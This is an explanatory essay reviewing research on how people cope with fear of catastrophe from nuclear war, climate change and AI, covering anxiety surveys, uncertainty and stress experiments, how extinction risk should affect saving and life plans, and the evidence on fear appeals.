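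Psychologists then largely abandoned the subject. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and Mian, 2026) found only 256 suitable articles published since the end of the Cold War, many of them isolated studies. Interest has recently revived, but researchers still lack tested questionnaires, according to *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap* (Association for Psychological Science). *New Study Reveals the Depth of Children's Nuclear Anxiety* (University of Sheffield) reports a sharp resurgence of the fear among children and suggests that adults make it worse by avoiding the topic. In 1983, 51% of students in California had never discussed nuclear war with their parents.

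### Climate change: from worry to impairment

In the best-known survey of climate anxiety, Caroline Hickman and colleagues questioned 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in 2021, 1,000 in each of ten countries. 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and 84% were at least moderately worried. Three-quarters said the future was frightening, and 56% agreed that humanity was doomed. More than 45% said their feelings about climate change negatively affected their daily lives. That share ranged from about a quarter in the United States to about three-quarters in India and the Philippines.

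The survey has some of the weaknesses of the nuclear studies. Hickman's team told respondents what the subject was and did not ask how climate change compared with money, exams or family trouble. The question about daily life also ranged from sleep and schoolwork to having fun and spending time in nature, so a yes could come from a student who lies awake every night or from one who no longer enjoys walking by a dried-up stream. A 2024 survey by Eric Lewandowski and colleagues asked almost 16,000 Americans aged 16 to 25 a similar question, and 38% said that their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives.

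Researchers get much lower numbers when they use clinical questions. Yale University's climate communication programme adapted a standard screening test to ask American adults about symptoms caused by global warming, and only about 3% reported potentially serious anxiety. Adults as a whole worry less than young people, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but age can hardly explain a gap between 3% and 38%. A large share of young people evidently feel that climate change makes some part of their lives worse, but probably far fewer have anxiety that would concern a clinician.

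It is also unclear whether climate worry makes people depressed or depression makes them worry about the climate. In *Views on climate change, climate action and mental health, in young people*, Kaya, Hawkins and McCabe (2025) think it could work both ways. Someone who finds the subject unbearable may start avoiding it, and avoidance is typical of depression. Depression can also make any future look hopeless. The researchers interviewed 27 British students. The 11 with many symptoms of depression were more pessimistic about whether anyone would prevent climate change, but a student in the other group also asked "what's the point of going on now?"

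The depressed students averaged 8.6 on an eco-anxiety scale that runs from 0 to 39, and the others averaged 4.4. The reported test implies an effect size (d) of about 0.56, which means a randomly chosen depressed student has a 65% chance of being more eco-anxious than a randomly chosen student from the other group. But the sample was so small that the difference could easily be due to chance. Both averages were also near the bottom of the scale, so even the depressed students did not generally have severe eco-anxiety.

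Emma Sciberras and Julian Fernando looked at which comes first in a 2022 study of more than 2,000 Australian adolescents, using data collected over eight years. Those who had worried a great deal about climate change throughout had more symptoms of depression at 18 or 19 than those whose worry had stayed moderate. Those whose worry had grown over the years did not. If climate worry usually caused depression, the second group should have become more depressed too. The results fit better with a minority of adolescents who are prone to both, though for some of them the worry may still have made the depression worse. (Whether worried people do more about climate change is a separate matter, which comes up later.)

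### AI: fear of extinction and fear of losing a job

Psychologists have published a good deal on "AI anxiety", but most of it is about fears other than catastrophe. A widely used questionnaire by Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang (2022) covers anxiety about learning to use AI, losing one's job to it, humanlike robots, and misuse or malfunction. Some items mention AI getting out of control, but a person can score high without thinking about extinction. An earlier list by Jian Li and Jin-Song Huang (2020) distinguishes eight kinds of AI anxiety, only one of which concerns existential risk. Other researchers study the effects of using AI. Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad*, review findings that it can relieve stress but can also increase anxiety and create dependency. A report of rising AI anxiety may therefore be about job loss or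 attachment to chatbots rather than catastrophe.

In YouGov surveys from 2025, roughly four in ten Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. But it is easy to tell a pollster this, and the answer doesn't show whether respondents ever think about extinction when they aren't being asked.

In a 2023 poll of American adults, the think tank Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. Yet 72% worried little or not at all in their daily lives about harm AI might do to society. That question covered every kind of harm, so the share who worried much about extinction must have been below 28%, and probably far below. Fiske found much the same pattern with nuclear war. Both polls came before the advances of 2026, which may have made more people afraid.

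A few people outside the field are very distressed. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) analysed posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and one for people who feel addicted to chatbots. They summarise a post by a younger user who had been following expert discussion of extinction. The user panicked about the future, feared for family members, felt that life had lost its meaning, and found all this exhausting. The case resembles that of Bella, the anxious patient in the previous section, but this user seems to have had no connection with AI safety work.

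Like the therapists' cases, this one can't show how common such distress is. Zhu and colleagues put 12% of posts in a category that includes existential risk, but some of those posts are calm technical arguments. The total number of posts is also uncertain, because they report 2,428 but their category counts add up to 1,185. They also write that hearing about AI risk is enough to cause panic in some young users, though they admit they can't tell whether AI caused a person's distress or added to existing problems.

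### How far the comparison holds

For all three threats, far more people say that a catastrophe is possible than show signs of harm from thinking about it. Researchers also get higher numbers when they name the threat first, and they have trouble telling whether the threat upset someone or whether the person was already unhappy and then began to worry about it. These similarities are a reason to distrust any single percentage for "anxiety about AI", including a reassuringly low one.

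The threat from AI may affect people differently from the threat of nuclear war. Attention to nuclear war faded within weeks of a frightening film, but many people now use AI at work and notice when it improves. That could keep the danger in their minds, or it could make AI so familiar that the danger seems absurd. AI also threatens people's jobs, which nuclear weapons did not. A worker who expects to be unemployed next year may think little about extinction, much as Californian teenagers worried more about their grades than about the bomb. Many people also hope that AI will cure diseases or make them richer, so they may feel more torn about it than an earlier generation, which simply feared nuclear war.

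The public's calm about nuclear war is weak evidence of how people who work on AI risk feel. Ordinary Americans could put nuclear war out of their minds because nothing in their day required them to think about it and they did not feel able to prevent it. According to Fiske's review, even antinuclear activists thought about it for only several minutes a day. A safety researcher may think about AI for eight hours a day, and took the job believing it might help.

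## Is an uncertain danger harder to bear than a certain one, and does it change long-term plans?

Bella, the anxious patient described earlier, was troubled partly because she couldn't tell whether humanity had one year left or five. Laboratory and medical studies suggest that not knowing can be worse than knowing, though none of them involved a threat quite like hers. Expecting a catastrophe also gives people a reason to save and study less, though that reason is weaker than it may seem.

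### Intolerance of uncertainty

Some people find not knowing distressing in itself, whatever they are waiting to find out. Psychologists call this lasting tendency intolerance of uncertainty. According to the review *Intolerance of uncertainty and psychosis*, it follows a bell curve across the population, so there is no natural cutoff between tolerant and intolerant people. High levels are common among people with anxiety, depression and eating disorders. Cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients learn to examine and test their fears, reliably reduces intolerance of uncertainty.

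The usual short questionnaire has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all characteristic of me") to 5 ("entirely characteristic of me"). According to *Is it time to stock up?*, a study of panic buying during the COVID-19 pandemic, seven statements concern anxiety about what is coming, such as "I can't stand being taken by surprise", and five concern being held back by uncertainty, such as "I must get away from all uncertain situations". Neither example mentions a particular danger, so two safety researchers with the same p(doom) could get very different scores.

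Ye, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Intolerance of uncertainty as a prospective predictor of generalized anxiety and depression*, tested whether intolerance of uncertainty comes before anxiety. They surveyed 5,291 Chinese students aged 10 to 18 three times over a year. Each standard deviation of higher intolerance at the start was associated with 62% greater odds of high anxiety a year later, after the researchers adjusted for earlier symptoms. If a student with average intolerance had a 10% chance of high anxiety, a student one standard deviation higher would have about a 15% chance. The effect on symptom severity was small, at 0.08 standard deviations.

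How near the danger is also matters. *Dispositional factors in the explanation of symptoms of depression, anxiety, health anxiety* cites research in which intolerance of uncertainty had a stronger effect on worry when people faced an imminent threat. Rapid progress in AI might therefore upset people like Bella more than their colleagues, even if they all changed their estimates by the same amount.

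### Waiting for an electric shock

*Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which 45 volunteers looked at pictures of two rocks, one at a time, and guessed whether a snake was underneath. Whenever there was one, they received a painful shock on the hand. A correct guess earned them five pence but did not prevent the shock. Over 320 rounds, the chance of a snake under a given rock varied between 10% and 90%. It changed every 26 to 38 rounds without warning, so the volunteers had to keep working it out.

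The researchers used each person's guesses to estimate how likely that person thought a shock was at any moment. If that probability is p, the uncertainty is

p × (1 − p)

If p is the probability of a shock, the uncertainty p(1 − p) is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%, and falls to 0.09 when p is 10% or 90%. The volunteers rated their stress 65 times, and their ratings followed this uncertainty more closely than they followed surprise at recent results or the other kinds of uncertainty the researchers tested. They were most stressed when they thought the chance of a shock was about 50%, and less stressed when they were nearly sure of one. Their pupil size and sweating followed the same pattern.

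This kind of uncertainty was the best of four explanations for stress in only an estimated 41% of volunteers, and recent shocks also raised stress. People whose stress followed the uncertainty more closely also guessed better (r = 0.37), so the stress was not obviously harmful.

Applying this formula to p(doom) would be a mistake, because it gives 1% and 99% the same score. It implies that Yampolskiy, who puts p(doom) at 99%, should be as calm as someone who puts it at 1%. This makes some sense in the laboratory, where a volunteer who expects a shock can brace for a moment of pain and knows it will soon be over, but nobody can brace for extinction that way. De Berker and colleagues also caution that chronic stress may work differently from the brief stress they studied.

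People can also be sure that something bad will happen without knowing when. *Fear, anxiety, and the extended amygdala* (Didier, Grogans and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 295 adults who waited for a shock accompanied by a gruesome photograph and a sound such as a gunshot. Sometimes they saw a countdown, and sometimes numbers in random order, which gave no clue to the timing. The average wait was the same, but people reported more fear and anxiety without the countdown (d = 0.72). This d compares people with themselves, so the earlier conversion for two separate groups doesn't apply. Here, a d of 0.72 implies that roughly three in four people would find the unknown timing worse.

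Holley, Varga and colleagues offer a reason in *Temporal Dynamics of Uncertainty Cause Anxiety and Avoidance* (2024). Suppose a shock must come at one of four moments, all equally likely. The chance is one in four at the first moment. If no shock comes, the chance rises to one in three at the second and one in two at the third, and the shock is certain at the fourth. The chance of a shock now, given that it hasn't come yet, is called the hazard rate. When a countdown shows exactly when the shock will come, the hazard rate stays at zero until the end.

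In one experiment, 42 people faced two kinds of 30-second wait. Shocks usually came early in one kind and late in the other. Judged from the start of the wait, a shock was equally likely in both kinds at each moment of the middle 20 seconds. But the hazard rate, which is the chance of a shock at a given moment if none has come yet, was higher in the early kind. People could earn a cent for each second they stayed, or leave and avoid the shock. They left the early kind more readily and earned 17.8% less from it. Of 21 people asked which kind made them more anxious, 19 chose the early kind.

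So part of what looks like a dislike of uncertainty may be a response to rising danger. Someone convinced that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2035, but unsure of the year, faces a rising hazard rate, because every quiet year leaves the same catastrophe fewer years in which to happen. Someone who doubts that it will happen at all may find quiet years reassuring. (How people react when a predicted date passes comes up later.)

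### Good news, bad news and no news

Huntington's disease is an incurable inherited brain disease that usually appears in adulthood. A child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. According to *Improving follow up after predictive testing in Huntington’s disease*, the direct genetic test dates from 1993. Before that, laboratories estimated a person's risk by comparing DNA from several family members and did not always get a useful answer.

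Wiggins, Whyte and colleagues (1992), in *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington’s Disease*, followed 135 people in the Canadian testing programme. Of these, 58 learned that their estimated risk had fallen, 37 learned that it had risen, and 40 had no change. All received counselling and filled in questionnaires about distress, depression and well-being before the test and again after 7 to 10 days, six months and a year.

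The people who received good news were less distressed at every follow-up. More surprisingly, those who learned they would probably develop the disease were no worse than before the test, and their distress and depression declined slightly over the year. The people whose risk had not changed reported lower well-being than at the start, and after a year they were more depressed than either of the other groups.

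This supports the idea that bad news can be easier to live with than no news, but doesn't prove it. Although people inherit the gene by chance, whether they get a clear answer could depend on which relatives were alive and willing to give DNA. People who got no answer may also have been disappointed after hoping for one, rather than worn down by years of uncertainty. Everyone in the programme had volunteered for testing, so they probably wanted an answer more than most people at risk do. Some of the differences between the groups also only just reached statistical significance.

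People who fear AI are most like the group with no answer, except that they have no test to take. The volunteers in the shock experiments found out within seconds, but someone worried about AI may wait decades, and a safe year doesn't rule out a disaster in the next one. Perhaps people get used to this. Americans in the 1980s rarely worried about nuclear war, even though they put their chance of dying in one at one in three, which is close to even odds, where uncertainty is greatest.

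The outcome of AI development, unlike a gene or the shocks, also depends partly on what people do, so false certainty about it is more harmful. A person who accepts a bad Huntington's result loses no chance to prevent the disease, but a safety researcher who finds relief in deciding that humanity is doomed may stop doing useful work.

### How much should a risk of catastrophe change a plan?

A pension is useful only to someone who lives to spend it in a world where money still matters. Suppose that each year there is a chance h that something makes a plan pointless. (This is a hazard rate again, now assumed to stay constant.) The plan survives the first year with probability 1 − h. If it does, it survives the second year with the same probability, so the chance that it survives both is (1 − h) × (1 − h). The chance that it survives T years is

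(1 − h)^T

A reward T years away is worth this fraction of what it would be worth if the future were safe. If h is 5% and T is 30, the fraction is 0.95^30, or about 0.21. A promise of £100 in 30 years is then worth as much as £21 would be in a safe world. Rewards that arrive sooner lose much less:

| Yearly risk | Reward in 4 years | Reward in 10 years | Reward in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
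| 5% | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.04 |

A constant yearly risk of 5% is very pessimistic, since it implies a 79% chance of catastrophe within 30 years. It also assumes that the danger never passes, whereas many people who fear AI expect one dangerous period. At an event on AI governance in London in June 2023, the organiser asked guests to mark their views on a graph. The largest cluster was around a 25% chance of catastrophe, with human-level AI about 20 years away. The second largest was around 75% and seven years. If people in the second cluster assumed a constant yearly risk, with a 75% chance of catastrophe in the first seven years, a pension 30 years away would have a weight of 0.003. If they thought survivors of those seven years would be safe, it would have a weight of 0.25, nearly a hundred times as much.

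Even a low weight doesn't make saving foolish. It reflects how likely a person is to need the money, but not how badly she will need it if she does. Imagine someone who earns all her income now, will have only her savings in retirement, and values each doubling of her spending equally. If she saves a share s of her income, and retirement has weight w, her best choice is the s that maximises

log(1 − s) + w × log(s)

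The share she saves is s = w / (1 + w). In a safe world w is 1, and she saves half. When w is 0.21, she saves about 18%. That is a large cut, but she still saves something, because the less she has saved, the more each extra pound will matter when she is old. State pensions and other factors complicate the choice for real people, but they too will have to live in the future if there is one.

Investments can also grow. At 5% a year after inflation, £100 becomes about £432 in 30 years, and 21% of that is £93. An employer who matches the contribution doubles the figure.

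The right value of h depends heavily on what counts as making a plan pointless. A saver might expect AI to make everyone so rich that pensions no longer matter, just as the engineer Alex thought it might cure ageing without his help. But AI could also take away people's wages, which would make savings matter more. Anyone who treats every drastic change as a reason not to save is probably setting h too high.

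In 1982 the antinuclear speaker Helen Caldicott raised a doubt similar to Alex's about flossing. She asked why parents should make children clean their teeth if the children weren't going to survive. But neglected teeth can start to hurt within two years, and even at a yearly risk of 5%, the chance of surviving that long is about 90%. A degree also brings benefits fairly soon, some of them while students are still studying. AI might make a particular skill worthless without killing anyone, but that is a reason to study a different subject rather than to stop studying.

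### Did people save less?

In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, the economist Joel Slemrod (1986) argued that fear of nuclear war had made Americans save less, because people who expect a shorter future have less reason to put off spending. One of his measures of the threat was the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists sets to show how close to catastrophe it thinks the world is.

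*Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990) compared 19 mostly rich countries. Where the share of people who thought a world war likely was 10 percentage points higher, private saving was 4.1 points lower, with other influences held constant. That is suspiciously large, because if only those extra 10% of people had changed their behaviour, each would have had to cut saving by about 41% of income. Perhaps milder fear affected everyone else too, but with only 19 countries, some other difference between them could easily have produced much of the result.

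Data on individuals are more convincing. In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, Russett and Slemrod (1992) used telephone surveys from 1990 and found that people who feared nuclear war more were less likely to save and planned to save less. The link remained after they controlled for many economic and psychological characteristics. This doesn't prove that fear reduced saving, because people with money troubles may be gloomier about everything. In *Did Americans' Expectations of Nuclear War Reduce Their Savings*, Russett and colleagues (1994) later analyzed American data and found that expecting war reduced saving in much, but not all, of the period from 1948 to 1993.

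A war that people expect to survive may have the opposite effect. *The Impact of Geopolitical Risk on Consumer Expectations and Spending* asked European households to imagine that the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East would last for a randomly assigned length of time. Households that imagined longer wars expected to be worse off and planned to spend less. The two findings are compatible, because expecting to be poor is a reason to save only for people who also expect to be alive.

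Recent American figures on AI are about the fear of losing a job. The Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026) found that the share of workers who feared losing their own job to AI rose from 5% in December 2024 to just over 10% a year later. In *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations*, Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler (2026) found that worried workers were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings. This seems odd, since unemployment is a reason to build up savings. They suggest that some of these workers may already have been short of money.

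The survey asked about jobs and about expected rather than actual saving, so it isn't evidence that people have stopped saving because they expect extinction. The full panel also has only about 1,300 household heads, so the worried group can hardly have included more than 130 people.

People may not respond much to dates either, although the survival discount depends heavily on them. In March 2024, researchers told randomly chosen groups of Americans that AI would threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. The groups given early dates were not significantly more alarmed. Someone who has thought about AI timelines for years might react differently.

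### Pensions, degrees and children

The organiser of the London event has also written a personal account of several years of worry about AI. At a party in 2022, an alignment researcher cheerfully explained that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, despite government incentives, because they all doubted they would need it. For weeks afterwards, the organiser wondered whether to pay in less too, and did so again a year later on seeing the cluster of notes at 75%.

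In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), Nate Soares, who heads an AI safety organisation in California, gives the same reason for not saving for retirement. These accounts show that some people act on the belief, but not how many. Plenty of young workers pay the minimum into their pensions for reasons unrelated to AI, and the organiser was recalling a conversation about other people's finances. The organiser was also unsure what caused the sense of doom that came most mornings in early 2023, and mentioned dark winter days, a general tendency to worry and a project without secure funding as possible causes.

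The evidence on education is just as anecdotal. The same account describes a doctoral student in machine learning who believed that AI would kill him and felt lonely because nobody in his laboratory took the idea seriously. A year later he had quit the PhD and felt much better, although he still thought AI would probably kill him. He may have quit because he was unhappy there rather than because he expected to die.

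Studies of how such dangers affect plans to have children have mostly been about climate change. In the survey of 10,000 young people by Hickman and colleagues, 39% said that climate change made them hesitant to have children. In 12 of the 13 studies that Hope Dillarstone and colleagues reviewed in 2023, people who were more concerned about the climate tended to want fewer children or none. These findings are mainly about attitudes and intentions. A hesitant 18-year-old may still have two children at 35, and someone who never wanted children may cite the climate because it seems a more acceptable reason.

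The findings only partly apply to AI. Some people in the climate studies feared for the child's future, as a parent worried about AI might, but others worried about overpopulation and what another person would consume.

The survival discount is also less helpful here than for pensions. At a yearly risk of 5%, a newborn would have only about a 40% chance of reaching 18 before a catastrophe. But a child's life has value from the start, and so does being a parent. Two couples who accept the same value of h could still decide differently, because one might think even a short, happy childhood is worth having while the other might refuse to expose a child to the danger.

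## When does fear lead to action, and when to avoidance?

Researchers who study health campaigns have long argued that frightened people try to reduce the danger when they see something useful to do, and try to reduce their fear instead when they don't. Experiments partly support this. Frightening messages work better when they come with a solution, but they seldom seem to do harm without one. However, most of these experiments concerned dangers such as smoking and tooth decay, which people can reduce on their own.

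### Two judgements

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in 1992, in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*. Earlier theories explained why frightening messages work, but not why they sometimes backfire. In the model, a person who hears about a danger makes two judgements in turn.

People first judge a threat by how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they give it no further attention. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, gives the example of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 American health officials advised about 80 million households to test for it. The test was cheap and simple, but the public hardly responded, because people underestimated the danger and assumed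 their own homes had less radon than average.

If the threat does seem serious, she then judges her personal efficacy, which requires both that the recommended response would work (response efficacy) and that she is able to carry it out (self-efficacy).

When people see a serious threat and an effective response to it, they start to control the danger. Someone who knows she could get skin cancer, for example, puts on sunscreen if she believes it works. If she sees no effective response, she controls her fear instead. She may avoid thinking about skin cancer, deny that she is at risk, or decide that whoever warned her was trying to manipulate her. These reactions interfere with useful ones, since someone who denies that he could catch HIV won't ask his partner to use a condom.

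In this model, the threat determines how strongly people react, and efficacy determines whether they act or turn to avoidance. Witte uses the term "critical point" for the level at which the threat begins to outweigh efficacy. People with low efficacy reach it at once, while those with high efficacy never do, and more fear makes them do more. People in between act more as the threat grows, until it suddenly seems insurmountable and they give up.

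The critical point is hard to use for prediction because threat and efficacy have no common unit. Nobody can say in advance how much confidence in sunscreen it takes to outweigh a given fear of cancer. But after an experiment, a researcher can explain almost any result by deciding that the participants were above or below the critical point.

### Someone told that AI may end humanity

Suppose a primary school teacher watches an interview that ends with an AI researcher saying that AI may well kill everyone within ten years.

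The threat could hardly be more severe, but the teacher may doubt that it will happen. If she thinks it is science fiction, she forgets about it, as most people did with radon. If she believes the researcher and wonders what she can do, she has no suggestions from him to consider. Witte expects people in this position to rely on their experience and prior beliefs. The teacher believes that technology companies ignore people like her, and she can't program, so both parts of her efficacy are low.

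The model therefore predicts that she will control her fear. She might put on a different video, tell herself that the experts would never let it happen, or conclude that the researcher wants publicity. A week later she is calm, and a pollster could not easily tell her apart from a colleague who never believed the researcher.

Suppose the researcher had asked viewers to phone their political representatives. The teacher can make a phone call, so her self-efficacy rises. But if she thinks one call changes nothing, her response efficacy stays low. She might expect the calls to have an effect if she knew that 50,000 other people were calling the same week. Her confidence in the joint effort would be collective efficacy, which Witte's two-part definition does not treat separately.

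The model also needs some adjustment for dangers that only governments or companies can remove. Witte plausibly puts fallout from nuclear weapons among the threats that people find serious but feel unable to do much about. But she also classes angry protests by people who live next to a nuclear reactor as a way of controlling fear. If the protests led a government to close an unsafe reactor, they would have controlled the danger. Anyone testing the model on AI would have to decide beforehand whether a march on an AI company counts as action or avoidance.

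Witte cites a survey near two French nuclear power stations after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Only 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened. European governments had mostly been telling people their reactors were safe.

### What 248 samples show

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled experiments on fear appeals, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each experiment, some people received a frightening message and others received a milder one or none. The experimenters then measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. On average, the frightening messages moved people in the intended direction (d = 0.29). This means a random person who received the frightening message had about a 58% chance of being closer to what it recommended than a random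 person who did not.

Frightening messages had about twice the effect when they included a statement that the recommended response worked or that people could carry it out (d = 0.43 against 0.21). This fits Witte's model. But messages without such a statement still had a small effect, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, behaviour or audience for which fear appeals backfired on average. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, the effects of very frightening and moderately frightening messages did not differ reliably. If the very frightening messages had pushed many people past a critical point into avoidance, they should have done worse, unless they also moved an equal number of more confident people to act.

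These results are weaker evidence against the model than they seem, because leaving a solution out of a message doesn't make people believe that none exists. A smoker who reads only about lung cancer still knows that he could stop smoking. The teacher knows of no such solution, so most of these experiments did not test her case.

A fairer test varies threat and efficacy separately and then measures behaviour. *Threatening communication*, a stricter meta-analysis, found only six studies that did this. In these, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and greater efficacy changed it only when the threat was high (d = 0.71). This is close to what Witte predicted, but six studies is a small number, and Witte expected a greater threat to backfire when efficacy was low, whereas these studies found no effect.

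The pooled experiments also studied threats very different from extinction. Of the 248 samples, 202 concerned health, and only 13 concerned the environment or society. The average effect in those 13 was similar (d = 0.24), but the estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could be almost zero. In 1965, Powell compared threats to listeners themselves, their families and the nation. The effects were −0.52, 0.84 and 0.01 respectively, but each sample had fewer than 30 people, so these differences mean little.

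Most of the experimenters measured attitudes or intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved people's attitudes to vaccines and their intention to get one. Only one study checked whether people had been vaccinated, and in that study the frightening message made no difference.

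### Frightening facts in 63 countries

Climate change is more like AI risk than smoking is, because no individual can stop it. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues tested 11 ways of motivating people to address climate change on 59,440 participants in 63 countries. They chose the 11 from 36 proposed by researchers around the world. The control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

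In one treatment, participants read that if they worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas, they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". They also read frightening facts about catastrophes that could happen within a young adult's lifetime. Other groups read about recent disasters in their own region, wrote a letter for a child to read in 2055, or learned that 99% of climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet.

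| Outcome | What participants did | Most effective treatment | Change from control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Rated the accuracy of four statements | Making climate change feel closer | 2.3% |
| Support for climate policy | Rated nine policies | Letter to a future adult | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share information | Said whether they would post a tip about eating less meat and dairy | Frightening facts | 12.1% |
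| Tree planting | Searched pages of numbers, with one real tree planted per page, up to eight | None | No increase |

Frightening facts had the largest effect in the tournament, but on an action that takes a few seconds. Participants who read them planted fewer trees than the control group. Planting also fell in the treatments that made climate change feel closer, had participants write the letter, or appealed to them to work together.

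Boredom may partly explain why some treatments reduced tree planting. Those treatments also took the longest, and searching through 60 numbers a page is tedious. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time people had already spent, five treatments appeared to increase planting, though frightening facts were not among them. Increases were also hard to detect because 53% of the control group had completed all eight pages and could not do more.

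Another possibility is that people who have just read about global catastrophe think eight trees are pointless. Witte's model would predict this. It would also fit the rise in sharing, because the tip described eating less meat and dairy as an easy way to fight climate change. But the team did not report how effective participants thought either action was, so this explanation remains a guess.

People who had agreed to share the tip may have felt that they had done their part. Vlasceanu and colleagues think this unlikely, because those willing to share also planted more trees. But that doesn't rule out the explanation, since people who care more about the climate would probably do more of both anyway.

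Frightening facts had mixed effects on doubters. They made even people who mostly disbelieved in climate change more willing to share the tip, but reduced support for climate policy among those whose belief was low or moderate. This matters for AI because participants' average belief in climate change was very high, at about 86 out of 100, whereas few Americans in the 2023 poll thought AI was likely to cause extinction soon. A frightening message about AI would reach many more doubters. (Experiments with such messages come up later.)

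All of this happened in one sitting, and people who agreed to share something may not have posted it. Messages can still produce action. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* describes a later tournament in which some treatments did, although telling people their carbon footprint did not. The next section covers a 2026 megastudy of climate advocacy.

### Do anxious people do more about the climate?

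In surveys, people who are more anxious about climate change tend to do more about it, but they also tend to have lower well-being. Clara Kühner and colleagues found this in a 2025 meta-analysis of 94 studies with about 170,000 participants, described in Eco-Business' *What is ‘climate anxiety’?*. According to Carbon Brief's *What is climate anxiety?*, people who regularly encounter information about climate change, such as scientists, journalists and teachers, tend to be more anxious. The same may be true of people who read about AI risk for a living.

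*How Does Eco-Anxiety Relate to Pro-Environmental Behavior?* (2026) pooled 20 studies of 34,206 people and found an average correlation of 0.24 between eco-anxiety and pro-environmental behaviour. This means that if two people are picked at random, the more anxious one has about a 58% chance of being the more active. The correlation was stronger for public and collective behaviour, such as activism (r = 0.36), than for private behaviour, such as saving energy (r = 0.22). That is encouraging for anyone who hopes fear of AI will lead to political action, since private precautions do little to protect against AI.

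But the results varied so widely that a new study in a different group could plausibly find a correlation anywhere from −0.22 to 0.61, so in some groups anxious people may well do less than others. One reason may be that some people can do more than others. The correlation was 0.30 among adults and 0.18 among adolescents, who can't usually vote or choose how to heat their homes. An editorial, *Climate change anxiety*, likewise suggests that action depends on whether people have realistic opportunities and think their efforts will have an effect.

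Part of the correlation may also come from how the questionnaires measure anxiety. One widely used climate anxiety scale includes questions about climate-friendly behaviour as well as questions about distress and trouble functioning. If researchers count the behaviour questions towards the anxiety score, people who already act will score as more anxious. In *Climate anxiety, pro-environmental behavior, and perceived barriers in university students*, an analysis of American data, the behaviour questions predicted what students did, while the distress questions predicted it weakly or not at all, depending on the method.

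Even a scale that measured only distress would not show whether distress causes action. *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action* reports a study of 2,087 British adults in which people who were more concerned about climate change were more likely to be anxious, and anxious people were more likely to act. Anxiety may have led them to act, or concern may have caused both the anxiety and the action. Similarly, high stakes may explain both the strain and the hard work of people in AI safety.

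Climate anxiety's apparent harm to well-being is at least as large as its apparent benefit. *A meta-analysis on the relationship between climate anxiety and wellbeing* (Gago, Sargisson and Milfont, 2024) found an average correlation of −0.30 between the two in 25 studies. By the same conversion, the more anxious of two people has the lower well-being about 60% of the time. This correlation doesn't show cause either.

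### Do reminders of death make people defensive?

According to terror management theory, people cope with knowing they will die by holding on to a worldview that will outlast them, such as a religion or nationalism. Reminding them of death should therefore make them defend that worldview more strongly. If so, talk of extinction might strengthen an engineer's belief in technological progress or a safety researcher's loyalty to her own movement.

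In a typical experiment, some participants think about their own death and others about something else, such as dental pain. They all then answer questions about patriotism or other values. A 2010 meta-analysis found an average effect of d = 0.82, which is very large for such a brief reminder.

The Many Labs 4 project repeated one of the best-known of these experiments, from 1994, with more than 2,000 people in 21 laboratories. The original researchers advised some of the laboratories. The average effect was only 0.07, and the data were compatible with no effect. FORRT's *Role of consciousness and accessibility of death-related thoughts in mortality salience effects*, an entry in a database of replications, lists this one as a failure.

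Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Tom Pyszczynski, one of the theory's founders, replied in 2020 that the team had departed from its own plan by including laboratories with too few participants. When the three left those laboratories out, they found the effect in the laboratories that the original researchers had advised. A psychologist who has argued with the theory's supporters for three decades also reports that his own laboratory has reproduced the effect more than a dozen times.

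To test how much such choices matter, Haaf, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*, reanalysed the data many times, varying the number of laboratories and the starting assumptions. Most of the analyses gave evidence against the effect, according to *Preprint*, a summary on the blog Bayesian Spectacles. Even if Chatard and his colleagues are right about the plan, an effect that appears only under a particular rule about which laboratories to count is unlikely to be anywhere near 0.82.

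Other recent work also goes against the theory. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more experiments, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans, in which reminders of death did not have the predicted effect. Rife et al. (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, did find support for an earlier step in the theory. In 22 laboratories, people who had imagined their own death had death-related thoughts more readily afterwards, especially without a delay. This does not show that such thoughts lead people to defend their country or beliefs. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no support for the theory's predictions about fear appeals that mention death, such as that they should work better after a delay.

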